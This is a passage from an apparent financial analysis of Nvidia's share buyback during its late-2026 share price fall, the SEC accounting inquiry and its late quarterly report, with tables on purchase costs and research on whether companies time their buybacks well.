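Research spending alone is also a poor test, because Intel spent $66 billion on research in the five years when it lost its lead. If Lazonick is right that the damage comes through management's priorities, it would show up first as late or disappointing products. Nvidia shows no sign of this yet. Vera Rubin, its newest generation of AI systems, was in full production by August and brought in $20 billion in the October quarter.

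## The fall in Nvidia's share price after the announcement

Nvidia's shares rose to a record of about $243 on October 6, 2026, eight days after the buyback announcement, and then fell to $125.53 by November 20. By December 4 they had recovered to about $139, still 39% below the price on the morning of the announcement. At that price the rest of the authorization would buy far more shares than the board could have expected in September. But Nvidia may not be free to buy them now, because its board is investigating senior managers and its quarterly report is late.

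### From $243 to $125 and part of the way back

| Date in 2026 | Share price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 28 | $229 | Nvidia announced the $150 billion increase |
| October 6 | About $243 | Record high |
| November 6 | About $187 | AI shares had fallen sharply the day before |
| November 13 | About $163 | Huang had resigned that week |
| November 19 | About $146 | Nvidia had reported its results two days earlier |
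| November 20 | $125.53 | Reuters reported that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting |
| November 27 | $149.30 | Huang had returned on November 23 |
| December 1 | $154.57 | AI shares had recovered somewhat |
| December 4 | About $139 | Nvidia said its quarterly report would be late |

Most of the approximate prices are calculated from percentage changes or losses of market value in press reports. The last price is based on the 7.8% fall on December 4 reported in Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) and a price quoted earlier that day in 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026).

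The decline began as part of a wider fall in AI shares. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%, as investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). By November 6 Nvidia had lost about $56 a share, almost half of the total drop from the record to the low. The board did not open its investigation of Huang until November 8, so this part of the fall had little to do with him.

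That investigation concerns Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing capacity. American officials accuse the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Huang resigned a few days later, after press reports about extramarital affairs (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation*, Fox Business). Nvidia lost $573 billion of market value that week, then the largest weekly loss for any company. It lost about $901 billion the next week, according to *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (Phillips, 2026).

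Nvidia reported its results on November 17, in the second of those weeks. Revenue had doubled from a year earlier, and Nvidia forecast further growth, but the shares still fell by about 10% between November 13 and November 19. Investors were probably more worried about who would run Nvidia and how long customers would keep spending than about the October quarter. News of the SEC inquiry also came out on the day of the results.

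On the same day, the board said it "did not intend to reinstate" Huang. It reversed that decision within a week, after President Trump, Vice President JD Vance and other officials pressed it to rehire him, according to an NBC News report cited by Inquisitr. The shares gained 23% from their November 20 low to December 1. Other AI shares recovered in the same days, so Huang's return explains only part of the gain.

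The price fell again on December 4, when Nvidia announced that its quarterly report would be late. *Nvidia nach Jensen Huangs Anhörung* (2026) also linked that day's fall to reports that OpenAI had missed its internal revenue targets. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and has guaranteed some of its future leases.

The buyback did little to support the share price. Between September 28 and November 20, Nvidia lost about $2.5 trillion of market value, eleven times the amount left in the buyback authorization. If analysts' September forecasts still hold, a share price of $139 is 10 times forward earnings, down from 16.5.

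### The SEC inquiry

The Wall Street Journal reported on November 17 that the SEC had opened a civil investigation of Nvidia that covers whether its disclosures misled investors. Three days later, Reuters reported that enforcement staff were looking at possible accounting issues. The New York Times confirmed this with its own sources, one of whom said the investigation was at an early stage and might not lead to charges. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) summarized all three reports.

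The SEC has not accused Nvidia of any wrongdoing, and many investigations end without any action. Neither Reuters nor the Times could say which accounting issues the SEC's staff are examining.

Both pointed to a change in how Nvidia reports revenue by country. It used to assign sales by the customer's billing address and now assigns them by the customer's headquarters, so Singapore no longer appears in the breakdown. The Financial Times found that revenue billed through Singapore had risen 70% to $104 billion by the time Nvidia stopped disclosing it. The breakdown matters to investors who want to judge how many chips might be reaching China in breach of American export rules.

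The effect on the buyback depends heavily on what the SEC is looking for. A dispute about how Nvidia divided its revenue among countries would leave total revenue and cash flow unchanged. If Nvidia had recorded sales too early, or sales it should not have recorded at all, its profits would be smaller than investors thought and the September share price would have been based on wrong figures. There is no public evidence that Nvidia did either.

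The SEC has examined Nvidia's accounting once before. Phillips writes that Nvidia's shares fell 81% in the year after it disclosed that inquiry in February 2002, and that the SEC closed the case after 19 months without a fine. Technology shares in general did very badly in 2002, which makes the comparison less alarming. Phillips also lists five large companies whose shares were all lower a year after such an inquiry became public, but five cases are too few to show that the inquiries caused the falls.

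The inquiries Phillips lists lasted from 18 months to almost three years. Nvidia plans to finish its buyback in January 2028, about 14 months after news of this inquiry broke, so it may well have to carry out the rest of the program while the SEC is still investigating.

### A late quarterly report

Nvidia usually files its full quarterly report on the day it announces its results. On November 17, it published only the results. Kress told a UBS conference on December 1 that she still expected to file the report on time, but on December 4, the last day allowed, Nvidia notified the SEC that it would be late. It was the company's first missed quarterly deadline since 2006.

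The notice discloses "material weaknesses" in Nvidia's internal controls, which are flaws in a company's procedures that could let a significant error into its accounts without anyone catching it in time. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) describes the notice as the fullest account yet of the board's investigation. Nvidia wrote that senior managers had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported their relationships as company policy requires. Investors should therefore no longer rely on Nvidia's earlier conclusion that its controls were effective, or on the opinion of its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, about them.

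Nvidia also said the weaknesses had not caused any misstatement in its published accounts. The figures for cash flow and buybacks up to July therefore stand for now, though with less assurance than before.

The investigation has also grown to cover Huang's relationships with Nvidia employees, and a relationship between Ajay Puri, the former head of sales, and a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro Computer. The company is also checking whether certain shipments of restricted products in Taiwan complied with American rules, and whether they affect its accounts, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026).

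Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, thought the delay was most likely because Nvidia had to add disclosures after Huang's testimony to the Senate on December 3, in which case the delay would not matter much. Luria said investors would worry more about corrections to earlier results. Nvidia corrected its results in 2006, after a review of how it had granted stock options.

If Nvidia files the report by December 9, the SEC will treat it as on time, and the company will keep access to the quick procedure large companies use to sell bonds. Borrowing may become more expensive anyway, since S&P Global Ratings said in late November that it might lower Nvidia's credit rating because of weaknesses in management and board oversight.

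### What Nvidia has bought since September 28

The only available figure for purchases since the announcement is the $7.7 billion that Nvidia spent by October 25, which left $227.3 billion for further buybacks. The late report will include the monthly purchase table. If Nvidia divides the quarter as it did the previous one, the table's last row will cover September 21 to October 25 and show what the company paid around the record high.

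The report may also show whether Nvidia bought back any shares in November. Its last annual report listed purchases made between the end of the financial year and the filing date. The share count on the new report's cover will be another clue, because companies must give the latest count available.

Nvidia has not announced a change in the pace of buybacks or added to the authorization since Kress confirmed the plan on November 17. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Approves $150 Billion Buyback Ahead of Huang's Congressional Hearings* (2026), published on November 27, refers to the September increase, not a second $150 billion.

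Every week without purchases raises the rate Nvidia needs later:

| If buying resumes | Weeks left | Needed per 13-week quarter |
|---|---|---|
| It never stopped after October 25 | 66 | $45 billion |
| In early December 2026 | 60 | $49 billion |
| In late February 2027, after the next results | 49 | $61 billion |

The scenario in the last row is unlikely, since Nvidia can probably resume some purchases before February. But $61 billion a quarter would be close to its entire net income for the October quarter. A four-month pause could push the end of the program past January 2028.

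### How many shares the money buys now

This table shows how many of its roughly 24.1 billion shares Nvidia could buy with the remaining $227.3 billion at different prices.

| Price per share | Shares bought | Part of the company | Rise in earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $243 (October 6) | 0.94 billion | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| $229 (September 28) | 0.99 billion | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| $139 (December 4) | 1.64 billion | 6.8% | 7.3% |
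| $125.53 (November 20) | 1.81 billion | 7.5% | 8.1% |

The last column doesn't include new shares issued to employees. Nvidia will also issue more of these if the price stays low, because an award worth $100,000 takes 719 shares at $139 but 436 at $229. The effect will build slowly, since Nvidia fixed the number of shares in existing awards when it granted them.

Buying back shares at the lower price benefits the remaining shareholders only if the shares are worth more than that price. If the fall was a mistake and each share is still worth $229, spending the $227.3 billion at $139 would raise the value of each remaining share to about $236, a gain of 2.9% at the expense of those who sold. If each share is worth only $100, the same purchases would reduce the value of each remaining share to about $97.

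The purchases Nvidia has already made look worse at the current price.

| Period | Spent | Average price | Worth at $139 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $40.4 billion | $143 | $39.2 billion | −$1.2 billion |
| First half of fiscal 2027 | $39.8 billion | $196 | $28.2 billion | −$11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of fiscal 2027 | $21.7 billion | $220 (assumed) | $13.7 billion | −$8.0 billion |
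| Total | $101.9 billion | $175 | $81.1 billion | −$20.8 billion |

The assumed price is between the $202 Nvidia paid in July and the October record. If the true price is $10 higher or lower, the loss for that quarter changes by about $0.6 billion.

This $20.8 billion will never appear in Nvidia's accounts, because a company does not record gains or losses on its own shares. It is a transfer from shareholders who kept their shares to those who sold, and it comes to less than $1 per remaining share. It would disappear if the price returned to $175.

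### Why a company may be unable to buy at the bottom

A company generally can't buy back its shares while it holds important undisclosed news, and a company in trouble often has the most such news when its shares are cheapest. So it isn't obvious that Nvidia should have bought heavily on November 20.

For example, the board announced Huang's return on Monday, November 23, one trading day after the low. If directors were already discussing it on the Friday, anyone who sold to Nvidia at $125.53 would not have known that the founder might be back the next week. A week later the shares were 19% higher, and the sellers would have had good reason to sue.

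Undisclosed bad news is different, because a company that buys back shares before releasing it harms itself. If Nvidia had bought at about $151 on December 3, the day it decided that investors could no longer rely on its statements about its controls, it would have paid about $12 a share more than the next day's close. Its lawyers would still advise against such purchases, because nobody can be sure in advance how investors will react to news, and a company under investigation has little to gain from a second dispute about its trading.

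Blackout periods commonly end a day or two after a company publishes its results. Nvidia's would have ended around November 19, just before the share price reached its low. By then, however, the board's investigation had been running for more than a week, and it hasn't finished.

Purchases under an existing advance plan can continue. The plan can include instructions for the broker to buy more when the price falls, for example $1 billion a week above $200 and $3 billion below $150. But management has to set these amounts in advance. If it raises them after learning something important, the law treats the change as a new plan and the company loses the protection. A plan written in August or September, when the shares cost more than $200, might not have included instructions for a price of $125.

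### Do companies time their buybacks well?

Managers often say that they buy when their shares are cheap. Research gives two answers that seem to conflict.

*Can Managers Time the Market?* (Dittmar and Field, 2015) used companies' monthly purchase tables to compare the price each company paid for its own shares with the average market price in the surrounding months. It found that companies paid less than average. The discount was largest among those that bought infrequently, and their shares then performed better than expected for up to three years. Companies that bought frequently showed much less skill at timing their purchases. Nvidia has bought shares in every quarter since the summer of 2023, so it belongs with the frequent buyers.

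*The Cost of Financial Flexibility* (Bonaimé, Hankins and Jordan, 2016) compared companies' actual share buybacks with what they would have earned by spreading the same money evenly over time. The actual buybacks earned about two percentage points a year less.

Both results can be true of the same company. Suppose it spends $900 million on buybacks in a year when its shares average $100, and pays $98 a share. The next year the price averages $50, cash is short, and it spends $100 million at $49. It has paid less than the average price in both years, yet it has paid $89 a share overall. If it had spent $500 million each year at the average price, it would have paid $67 a share. The first study measures skill at picking weeks or months, while the second also captures the tendency to spend most in good years, when shares are expensive.

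Nvidia's purchases follow that second pattern. It spent about twice as much per quarter in the first half of fiscal 2027 as in fiscal 2026, and paid 37% more per share. If it had spread the $101.9 billion in the table above evenly over the seven quarters, it would have bought roughly 38 million (6.5%) more shares. It could have afforded this, since its free cash flow in fiscal 2026 was more than twice what it spent on buybacks. But management could not have known in 2025 how fast the share price and cash flow would rise.

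Spending a steady $45 billion a quarter would therefore be a sensible way to carry out the rest of the program. That sum buys 196 million shares at $229 and 324 million at $139, so Nvidia would buy more shares when the price is low. The advantage disappears if investigations prevent the company from buying while the price is low and it has to catch up after the price has recovered.

### Share sales by insiders

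Some Nvidia insiders sold shares while the company was buying them back, including Mark Stevens, a venture capitalist on its board, who sold in September. Such sales are weak evidence that the seller expected trouble, though they look bad when a board has declared its confidence in the company, and worse after the share price has fallen by a third or more.

The significance of an insider sale depends largely on when the seller decided to make it. Directors and executives must report their trades within two business days and state whether they traded under an advance plan. They must now wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and making the first sale, so any plan behind a September sale was adopted by early July, well before the $150 billion announcement and months before the news about Huang.

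If a director chose the date freely, the sale would need more explanation. Even so, selling in September would have been a strange way to profit from advance knowledge of the buyback, because the announcement raised the share price and the record high came a week later. Knowing about Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive would have been a better reason to sell, but Huang told the Senate that he had not disclosed it to the board.

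Studies of insider trading generally find that sales are less informative than purchases. *Are Insider Trades Informative?* (Lakonishok and Lee, 2001) found that insiders' purchases helped predict returns, mainly at small companies, but their sales did not. People sell for many reasons, such as paying tax or diversifying their investments. *Decoding Inside Information* (Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski, 2012) separated insiders who traded in the same month each year from those with no such pattern, and found that only the irregular trades, including sales, helped predict later returns. A director's sale is therefore more informative when considered with their trading history than on its own.

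Another concern is that insiders can sell their shares at the higher price after a buyback announcement. Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, found in *Stock Buybacks and Corporate Cashouts* (2018) that twice as many companies had insiders selling in the eight days after an announcement as on an ordinary day. Timing may explain part of this, because many companies announce buybacks with their results, which is also when insiders are allowed to trade again. Nvidia announced its increase a month after its August results, so this would not explain a cluster of insider sales in the first days of October.
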